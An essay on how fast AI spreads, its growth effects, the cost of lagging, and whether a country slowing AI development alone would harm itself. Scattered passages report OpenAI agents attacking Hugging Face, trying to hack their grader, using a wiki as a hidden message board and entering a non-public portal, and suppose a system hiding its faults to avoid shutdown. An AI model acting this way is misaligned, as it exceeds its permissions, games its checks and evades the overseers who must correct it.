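Counting from GPT-2's release, AI has spread about as fast as the internet. But few people outside research ever used GPT-2. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45 per cent of workers in about three and a half years. Appel and colleagues also start from about then, and conclude that AI took two years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in around five. AI has clearly spread faster than the personal computer, but whether it has spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date.

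Businesses have been slower to adopt AI than their employees. Esposito and Zhang report that 24 per cent of American employers were using AI in some part of the business by October 2026, up from 17 per cent eleven months earlier. Workers also tried computers and the internet before many firms had reorganised around those technologies.

The gap between rich and poor countries is much smaller for AI than it was for the internet. In 2001 about 29 per cent of people in developed countries were online, compared with about 3 per cent in developing countries, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The share of working-age people who now use AI is close to 29 per cent in the Global North and 16 per cent in the Global South. The two sources group countries differently and the internet figures include children and the elderly, but these differences could not explain why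 the gap was ten to one then and is less than two to one now. AI has spread more evenly because it runs on phones and networks that people already had.

### What AI adds to growth

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on growth from its effect on single tasks. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known cautious estimate. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do or speed up about 20 per cent of work, that firms would find it profitable for 23 per cent of that within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the three gives the gain in total factor productivity:

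20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

This is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Extra investment raises the effect on output to a little over 0.1 points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from early experiments with chatbots in jobs such as writing and customer service. AI agents can now carry out long tasks by themselves. Microsoft reports that accepted code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. If firms used AI for all of the exposed work and saved twice as much, the same formula would give 5.8 per cent over ten years, or nearly 0.6 percentage points a year. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research.

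The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) is more optimistic. It estimates that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in the United States and Britain over ten years. The gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, because they have smaller finance and technology sectors and adopt AI more slowly. The estimates depend mainly on how fast AI is adopted, and the top of the range also assumes that AI becomes useful for more tasks. The evidence so far favours the higher estimates, since American firms have adopted AI quickly and it can do much more than in early 2025.

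The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates effects of similar size. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper, assumes that a country's gains depend on its mix of industries, its readiness to use AI and its access to data and chips. On those assumptions, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, depending on how fast countries adopt it. AI use has since grown about twice as fast in the Global North as in the South, which fits the IMF's expectation that rich countries will gain more.

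Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, forecast a larger effect in 2023. It estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years if firms adopt it widely. Economists at Anthropic reached 1.8 points in November 2025 by estimating how much time Claude saved in a sample of conversations. Two months later they lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, after allowing for tasks that Claude failed. Both estimates assume that AI gets no better than it was at the time, but it has already improved.

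The highest forecasts assume that AI and robots can do nearly everything people do. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examined this possibility in 2021 and defined *explosive growth* as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. Dario Amodei suggested in January 2026 that 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible. AI has improved faster than most researchers expected in 2021. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect human-level AI within one to four years. But machines still do little of the world's physical work without people, and AI has not made any country's economy grow at close to 20 per cent a year.

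Early jobs data cannot show which forecast is right. Esposito and Zhang found that up to March 2026, American industries with more work suited to language models had neither gained nor lost jobs noticeably faster than similar industries. They point out that a technology spreading over seven years would look the same in these statistics as one that had no effect.

### The cost of one, two and five years

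If AI adds c to the leaders' growth each year, a country that is L years late is missing the last L years of gains. Its income is then lower than it would have been on time by:

gap = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + c)^L

For small contributions, this is almost the same as multiplying c by L. The table shows the results for four contributions that cover most of the forecasts.

| AI's contribution to growth | One year late | Two years late | Five years late |
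|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year (Acemoglu) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 points a year (middle of the IMF's range) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 points a year (Goldman Sachs) | 1.5% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| 20 points a year (top of Amodei's range) | 17% | 31% | 60% |

In a country with an income of $50,000 per person, a two-year lag would cost each person about $500 a year if AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. A five-year lag would cost each person about $3,600 a year if AI adds 1.5 points, and about $30,000 if it adds 20.

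These figures are upper bounds on the gap in any one year, provided the late country later catches up and AI never adds more to growth than the table assumes. The gap starts at zero, reaches the table's figure only after AI has added the assumed amount to growth every year for the full length of the lag, and closes once the leaders' gains slow. If AI added 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, a country five years late would lose about three quarters of one year's output in total, by the same calculation used for steam and computers.

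The first three rows are within historical experience. In the late 1990s, computers and communications equipment added more to American growth than Goldman Sachs expects from AI. The fourth row is outside that experience, because even the fastest-growing economies of the twentieth century, which could copy a huge stock of foreign technology, rarely sustained growth of more than 10 per cent a year.

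The table probably overstates the loss from most kinds of delay, because it compares having AI with having none. A country that held back only the newest models would still use the older ones. The IMF's 2025 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* estimates the effect of one partial restriction. It projects that AI will raise European productivity by about 1 per cent over five years. Rules on AI safety, data privacy and who may do certain jobs could reduce this gain by over 30 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent of output after five years, if they halved AI's usefulness in the work they cover.

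The table could also understate the loss if the late country never used AI as effectively as the leaders did, as seems to have happened with computers in Europe.

### When a lead keeps widening

The figure for a given lag stays fixed only if the leaders' growth is steady. Two changes could make their growth speed up.

First, AI could improve itself. If better AI does research faster, each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Second, AI could build its own capital. Today a country that doubles its machines gets much less than double the output, because it has no more workers to run them. If robots could do the work and also build more robots, factories and power stations, doubling the machines would double the workforce too. Output would then grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves. This alone would make output grow very fast but at a steady rate. Combined with improving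 technology, it could make growth faster every year, which is called *superexponential growth*.

The simplest version assumes that a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Suppose one country follows this path and another follows exactly the same path L years later. If the leader is growing at a rate g at a given moment, then:

leader's output ÷ late country's output = 1 + g × L

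This resembles the formula for steady growth, except that g keeps rising. The next table shows what happens to a country that stays exactly one year behind.

| Leader's growth rate at that moment | Late country's output, relative to the leader |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 98% |
| 20% a year | 83% |
| 100% a year | 50% |
| 900% a year | 10% |

In this example, the late country's growth keeps accelerating and its lag stays the same length, but its output still falls from 98 to 10 per cent of the leader's.

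Most of the acceleration would come near the end. A country that started out growing at 2 per cent a year would need 45 years to reach 20 per cent, but only four more to reach 100 per cent. One year after that, output in the model becomes infinite, which is impossible. Shortages of energy, materials or ideas would have to slow growth before then, and once the leader slowed, the late country could start to catch up. The model therefore supports the idea that a lead could grow very large for a time, but not that it would be permanent.

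### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson examines the most extreme version of this outcome in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. He asks whether the leading country in AI could come to produce over 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his answers speculative and notes that most economists do not expect even human-level AI to speed up growth much.

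His main argument is that under superexponential growth, larger economies grow faster. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and grows by 10 per cent a year at first, while the smaller one grows by 5 per cent. If each growth rate rises in proportion to output, the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one after five years and 11 times after nine. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would stay twice as large.

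Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

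The comparison with Britain looks too generous. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Britain's share of world output tripled, from about 3 per cent in 1700 to 9 per cent in 1870. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce half of the world total, only just reaching Davidson's threshold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc could meet the condition more easily than a single country.

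Another obstacle is that no country makes everything it needs to grow. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which the United States would need years to replace. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but replies that a country whose output doubled every year could recover quickly, and that it could also cut its trade ties gradually.

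The same problem exists within a country. If tasks that AI cannot do make up half of the cost of production, and every product needs a fixed amount of them, then making everything else free can at most double output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2017 paper that the tasks hardest to improve can limit growth even when machines do most of the work. Explosive growth therefore requires AI and robots to do almost all work, including in mines and on building sites.

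Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. Others can copy new technologies that the leader has to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it helped its rivals by publishing a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on each answer. Foreign developers can also train their models on the answers of any AI sold online, and engineers can take apart imported chips and robots.

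Commercial interests would push in the same direction. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI instructing workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales and accept lower output at home.

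Imitation could become harder if AI took over research. In a comment on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's version on the online forum LessWrong, one reader argued that leaks and spying would then largely stop, because no human would know the secrets. The reader thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. But secrecy would protect only the country's methods. Others could still learn from any AI or robots it sold, and if it sold neither, it would lose most of its foreign income.

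Davidson thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to act as a bloc and extend today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Even then, the others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless it had used its lead to take something they could not copy. His example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

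Under these conditions, a late country's losses depend heavily on whether the leading countries let it buy and copy what they make. A country inside the leading bloc could build AI years late and still share in the growth, while a country outside it might see the gap in output keep widening even if its engineers were only a year behind.

### Importing AI

Most countries already import most of their AI. Singapore, Norway and Ireland are among the five heaviest users in Microsoft's data, and none of them has a company that builds leading models. If people in these countries can use each new model on the day of its release, they have no lag in access, no matter how far behind their own AI industries are.

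Importing AI saves a country the cost of developing it. According to Esposito and Zhang, private investment in AI in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025, more than half of Norway's yearly output. Importers pay for part of this through the prices of the services they buy. Davidson points out that their share of the gains depends on competition among suppliers. A single supplier could charge enough to keep most of the benefit, whereas competing suppliers would have to leave most of it to their customers.

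Past technologies have mostly benefited their users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that between 1948 and 2001 American companies kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. AI companies may keep more if only two or three of them can afford to build the best models, but they would have to keep far more before importing AI became a bad deal.

The main danger is losing access to AI, because it usually reaches customers as an online service, which the supplier or its government can withdraw within hours. A country that had imported a steam engine or an electric motor could keep running it even after a quarrel with the seller.

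In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest models (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The department cited national security without giving details. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The direct cost to other countries was probably tiny. If the two models had been adding 1 per cent to a country's output and nothing could replace them, losing them for 19 days would have cost about 0.05 per cent of a year's output. The true figure must be far lower, because one of the models, Fable 5, had been on general sale for only three days, and customers could still use older models and other companies' models.

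A longer ban a few years from now could do much more harm. Once a bank or hospital has reorganised around AI, it may no longer have the staff or software to work without it. Suddenly losing AI could then be worse than never having had it, at least until the old methods were working again. The harm would also depend on how many suppliers the ban covered, and most of the leading ones are American.

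Countries can protect themselves by buying from companies in several countries and by keeping copies of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, but a country needs enough computing power to run it. If a ban cut the country off from newer models, its lag would grow by a year for every year the ban lasted. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, a two-year ban would leave the country about 3 per cent poorer than if it had kept up.

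Poorer countries may have less to lose from such a ban, because weak electricity supplies, slow connections and a shortage of skills hold back their use of AI even when every model is available. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks that they adapt to local languages and needs.

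## Would a country that slowed AI alone ruin itself?

A country that slowed AI alone probably wouldn't ruin itself if it leads in AI, slows only the development of new models, and does so for a year or two. The race argument depends on five claims, and only the claim that rivals would carry on has strong support. A country could lose much more if AI starts to improve itself so quickly that nobody can close a gap of a few months. No past technology offers a good test of that possibility.

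### The debate of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei published his call for slower development on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him.

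Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

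He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce such risks. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

President Trump replied the next day. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that winning the race would itself help to deal with the risks. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Scott Bessent also argued that the United States must stay ahead of China.

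Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Instead, he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

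In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. If Congress passed it before China agreed to anything similar, the United States would be slowing alone. That looks unlikely for now, since Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI.

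The claim that a country would ruin itself by slowing alone has five premises:

1. Rivals will not slow down.
2. A slowdown puts the country behind by an equal amount of time.
3. A lag in developing AI becomes a lag in using it.
4. That lag is very costly.
5. The country cannot recover what it lost.

The conclusion needs all five. They are not independent, however, because very fast self-improvement by AI would make the last two more likely together.

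### Would rivals carry on?

China has given no sign that it would slow down because the United States did. Its state media called Amodei's proposal a containment strategy, and because Trump has refused to cooperate, there is no joint limit for China to accept. Bauschard (2026) criticises the idea of an AI race in *The Race to What?* but still agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

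Anthropic makes a more ambitious case for staying ahead by describing two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has protected its advantage in *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It has tightened its export controls on chips and disrupted *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Democracies have also adopted AI faster, and they set the rules for it. In the second, the United States has done nothing and Chinese firms have caught up. Anthropic thinks China is most likely to cooperate on safety in the first scenario. The company competes with Chinese firms, so it would gain commercially from these policies.

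The history of nuclear weapons gives little support to the idea that a large lead brings an agreement, though one case proves little. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal.

Governments could choose to coordinate so that no country has to slow AI alone. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking that each side follows them.

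For now, a government should assume that its rivals will keep developing AI if it slows down, but they will not necessarily overtake it. The essay *America First* asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development on its own, since in its view no other country can produce a frontier model.

### How far behind would the country fall?

A slowdown of one year does not put the leader a year behind. It first uses up the lead. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the best American models are six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Suppose China keeps its present speed and the United States slows to a fraction r of that speed. Then:

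time until China draws level = American lead ÷ (1 − r)

| American speed, relative to China's | With a six-month lead | With a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 18 months |
| 0 (a complete stop) | 6 months | 9 months |

If the United States stopped completely for a year, it would therefore end up three to six months behind China, but if it moved at half of China's speed for that year, it would end up level or slightly ahead.

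If the United States slowed down, China probably would too, because it copies much of what American companies do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. Scott Alexander writes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that each country soon copies or steals most of the other's advances.

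Suppose half of China's progress comes from its own research and half from copying, and the copied half shrinks in proportion when American progress slows. If the United States slowed to half of China's present speed, China would slow to three quarters of its present speed. A nine-month American lead would then last three years, instead of the 18 months it would last if China didn't slow. Nobody knows the true share, and distillation and theft are hard to measure from outside. If copying matters this much, it also explains why the American lead is so short.

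The best argument that a slowdown would cause a lag at least as long as the slowdown itself is that advantages in AI reinforce each other. Companies now use their best models to help build the next ones, so a company that delays one model also has a weaker tool for its later research. Wang adds that American firms' high revenue attracts talented engineers, including many from China. Some might leave if the work became slower and paid less. But most would need somewhere better to go, and China has much less compute to offer them.

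Many safety rules would hardly slow development. When Alexander wrote, the American safety laws under discussion mostly required companies to publish safety plans and test their models. He puts the cost of these laws on the order of 1 per cent of the cost of training a model. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If safety rules wasted 1 per cent of American compute, the ratio would fall from 7 to about 6.9. Alexander's estimate does not cover the speed limits that Amodei proposed in November, which would slow development more because that is their purpose.

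### Would slower development mean slower use?

A country that slows development can keep using the models it already has. Most American employers do not use AI yet, and they could spend years reorganising their work around existing systems, as factory owners did with electric motors. According to Ding's theory, this reorganisation matters more than the next model.

But a new model can raise use immediately, as GPT-5 helped do in South Korea. Future systems that can do whole jobs on their own may also need less reorganisation than today's. If so, a country without the newest model would miss much of the benefit. The third premise is therefore more plausible for AI than it was for electricity.

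A country that falls behind in developing AI is more likely to fall behind in military use than in the rest of its economy, which might still be able to buy or copy what it needs. If the United States fell behind China, an American design firm could download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, but the American military could hardly trust that model to defend its networks.

A country could race to build better models and still fall behind in some uses of AI. Alexander thinks China is most likely to lead in applying AI, because it already outperforms the United States in most forms of advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure such as high-speed railways. China could use AI more in its factories even if American laboratories stayed ahead.

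### How costly would the lag be?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, compares pausing AI with pausing electricity in 1880. It is a good comparison for a permanent or very long pause. Electricity killed people and caused fires, and engineers learned from using it how to make it safer. A country that had waited for proof of safety might have gone without electric motors, refrigerators and radio for generations.

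The history of electricity suggests that a short pause would not ruin a country. The large gains from electricity came after 1915, so a country that had waited from 1880 to 1885 and then caught up would have lost very little. Slowing AI development would be more like keeping the electric motors a country already had and waiting a few years for better ones.

On most forecasts, a one-year lag in AI would lower a country's income by no more than about 1.5 per cent. The loss would be 17 per cent if AI added 20 percentage points a year to growth. A rich country could easily survive the smaller losses, so the claim that slowing AI alone would ruin it depends on very fast growth or on how AI affects the country's power.

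Bauschard thinks the link between a lead in AI and power is the weaker part of the case. He calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and skilled engineers also decide wars, and China might react dangerously if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. These are fair objections, but short leads have occasionally been decisive, as when Prussia defeated Austria in 1866.

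Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. A lag would do the most damage if AI became extremely powerful within a few years, but racing would also be more dangerous in that case, because an accident would do the most harm. Someone who expects AI to resemble computers has less reason to fear either a lag or an accident.

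### Could the country recover?

Chris Brose, the president of the American defence company Anduril, makes the best case that a country that slowed AI alone could not catch up later. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes his argument. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, he says, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. But AI helps to build better AI, so he believes that if your models are weaker, it may be "impossible for you to ever catch up".

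If that were already true, China, which is six to nine months behind, would have lost the race, and the United States would have no reason to fear being overtaken. Brose could reply that AI began to help seriously with its own development only in the summer of 2026, so the decisive period is still to come. That is reasonable, but it supports keeping some lead rather than going as fast as possible, because a country that slows down and stays ahead avoids the position he fears.

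Anthropic's scenarios also assume that a country can catch up. In one of them, China reaches the frontier by 2028 because it gets enough chips. The United States has far more chips, so it should also be able to catch up if it lost its lead.

The loss could be permanent if a rival won a war during the lag, and very hard to reverse if growth kept accelerating. Otherwise a rich country can recover, as Britain's factories did between the world wars. Whether AI will be different depends on how far it can improve itself without more chips, experiments or people, which researchers do not yet know.

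### The compute balance

Avi Parrack makes the most detailed case that the United States could slow down without undue risk to its national security in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an essay for Forethought. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running research and development on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. The government could, for example, cap the compute that companies use for research. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and considers only national security. Parrack concludes that the risk is acceptable because the United States' real advantage over China is its lead of several years in compute, not its lead of a few months in research.

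Parrack first argues that pacing might slow AI development little or not at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, used a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. A company that avoided these failures might finish as soon as one that rushed. However, the evidence comes mostly from one company, and other companies kept working while OpenAI dealt with its problems.

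Time would also let American companies protect themselves against spies. If China can steal a trained model or the methods behind it, it can erase much of the American lead almost immediately. A sprint could then mostly benefit China. Parrack cites research by RAND, an American research organisation, to show that the companies are not on course to withstand a determined state. But pacing helps only if the companies spend the time on security.

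The other two arguments concern compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but this compute is divided among several companies, so a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a company run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But experiments often depend on earlier results, so if the two companies' models are equally capable, 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast.

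These two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute:

relative speed = √(relative compute) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9

An American company could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29 per cent (1 ÷ 3.5) of its own research compute, though its progress would slow by nearly half. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese company, it would still progress about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow, and it could use the rest of its compute for safety and security.

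Parrack's final argument is that the United States could also run far more AI than China. With models of equal quality, nine times the compute means about nine times as many AI workers in offices, factories and the armed forces. The ratio would be higher if China spent heavily on research. Let R be American compute divided by Chinese compute, and s the share of its compute that China spends on research. If the United States spends the same amount on research as China does, the ratio of what remains for use is:

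compute left for use = (R − s) ÷ (1 − s)

With R at 9 and s at one half, this is 8.5 ÷ 0.5, or 17 to 1. The table shows the result for other estimates of the compute balance. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total compute and China 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4. The last two rows are illustrations for countries without a lead.

| Compute relative to the rival's | If the rival spends 25% on research | If the rival spends 50% on research |
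|---|---|---|
| 9 (Parrack) | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 7 (Hoover Institution) | 9 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 6.4 (RAND) | 8 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | Nothing left |

The American advantage is large on all three estimates. The idea is older than Parrack's essay. A shorter version of the essay, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, credits the idea to Lennart Heim of RAND and to IFP.

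### How far to trust the compute argument

The figure of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with an American lead of only six to nine months. If American companies were already working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, that lead would grow by nearly 11 months every year. Chinese companies may be making up the difference by copying, or compute may have begun to speed up research only recently, as AI took over more of the work. Parrack relies mainly on the second explanation, and the effect would grow as AI improves. But if copying is the main explanation, American companies cannot turn their faster research into a longer lead until they stop the copying.

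Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. In the comparison between companies, if two equal Chinese companies merged their research, the American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and it would work about 1.3 times as fast as they did. If four merged, the American company would have less compute than they did and would work slightly more slowly. The American government could respond by pooling its own companies' research, but competition law and rivalry between the companies would make this difficult.

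The ratio of 17 to 1 assumes that all American companies together spend only as much on research as China does. If four of them each spent that much, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. That is still a large advantage, but AI workers are useful only if there is work for them. Nine times as many AI systems would not give the United States nine times as many ships or drones, because factories and materials limit how many it can build.

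A lead in compute may not last either. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends a forecast of very fast progress, concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI starts to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s. By then China may make its own advanced chips, and it already has an advantage in energy. This is a serious problem for pacing, since slowing down could delay the most important years of AI development until the United States has less of an advantage. The essay estimates that strict export controls, extended to chip-making equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s.

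Pacing therefore depends on export controls. Parrack still worries that these controls could fail during a slowdown, or that the United States could lose its lead by accident. A government could reduce both risks by checking regularly how far ahead it is and speeding up again if the gap became too small. It would have to estimate its lead from incomplete information, because Chinese companies don't have to reveal their best models.

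### Countries without a lead

The compute argument does not apply to a country with less compute than its rival, and China is the clearest example. On Parrack's ratio, if the United States spent just an eighth of its compute on research, China could not match that amount even by using all of its own. If China slowed down alone, it would fall further behind, though its lag might grow more slowly than the calculation suggests because it could still copy American advances.

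Most other countries' companies do not compete for the lead. If RAND's percentages are shares of the world total, all countries except the United States and China together had about 11 per cent of the world's compute. A country such as Italy could slow its own development of advanced models and lose little, as long as its firms could still use foreign ones.

But a slowdown by one of these countries would do less for safety. The most dangerous systems would still be built elsewhere, and an AI that spread across the internet would spread there too. Only a country at the frontier can delay new dangers by acting alone, and it also has the most room to slow down.

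### When delay is worth its price

A delay is worth its price if the harm it prevents is larger than the income it costs. For a technology that eventually raises output by a fixed percentage, each year of delay costs that percentage of one year's output in total. Delay is then worthwhile if:

reduction in the probability of disaster × cost of the disaster > eventual gain × years of delay

The table gives the smallest reduction in probability that would justify a one-year delay.

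| AI's eventual gain in output | If the disaster costs one year's output | If the disaster costs ten years' output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| 15% | 15 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 100% | 100 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

An attack causing $300 billion of damage, within the range Amodei fears, would cost the United States only about 1 per cent of a year's output. Preventing it would not justify delaying a 15 per cent gain by a year. The case for a costly delay therefore depends on the risk of much larger disasters, which Amodei also expects to become possible as AI improves. The calculation leaves out deaths, which would strengthen the case for delay, and lives that AI could save through better medicine, which would weaken it. It also overstates the cost of slowing only the development of AI.

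A country that slows AI alone prevents less harm than it would if its rivals slowed too. If a rival's AI could cause the same disaster a few months later, the country might bear the full loss from slowing down and get only part of the protection. But if the country leads and the rival mostly copies it, slowing down delays the danger from both.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast a society should adopt a risky technology. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to be very harmful. A disaster would do more damage if the technology were more widely used, and some industries might be unable to return to their old methods. As time passes without a disaster, people have more reason to think the technology is safe.

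Each year without trouble is evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, there is a 25 per cent chance each year of the danger becoming apparent. After one year without trouble, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 7.7 per cent. After three years it is 4.5 per cent, and after five years 2.6 per cent. Waiting is valuable because a society that learns of the danger early has fewer industries stuck with the technology.

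In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt such a technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. Firms left alone adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm. If the damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because there would be more to lose by the time anyone discovered the danger.

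In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans argues instead that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. In the example above, if nobody had used the technology, people would learn nothing from five quiet years, and the chance of danger would still be 10 per cent. Gans shows that when learning depends on use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can stop using the technology once it finds problems.

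Both models are about adopting AI, whereas Amodei wants to slow its development, but his reasons draw on both. He agrees with Gans that people can learn a great deal from using the technology, and thinks researchers can do so by studying today's models. He wants time for this before companies build models whose harm might be irreversible, which is also Acemoglu and Lensman's concern. On this view, it makes more sense to slow development and keep using existing systems than to slow deployment, which would reduce income and mean researchers would learn less.

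The approach works only if researchers can learn about the dangers of later models from current ones. The attack on Hugging Face was a useful warning because the agents were strong enough to misbehave but too weak to do much damage. A more capable system might hide its faults until it was too late to switch it off. In that case, researchers wouldn't learn enough from either waiting or wide use, and would need better ways to test models before release.

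A country that slows alone can also learn from accidents elsewhere, as late adopters of earlier technologies often did. But it has to hear about them, and companies and governments have reasons to keep them secret. The hotline between the United States and China could help them share news of accidents, even if they never agree on how fast to develop AI.
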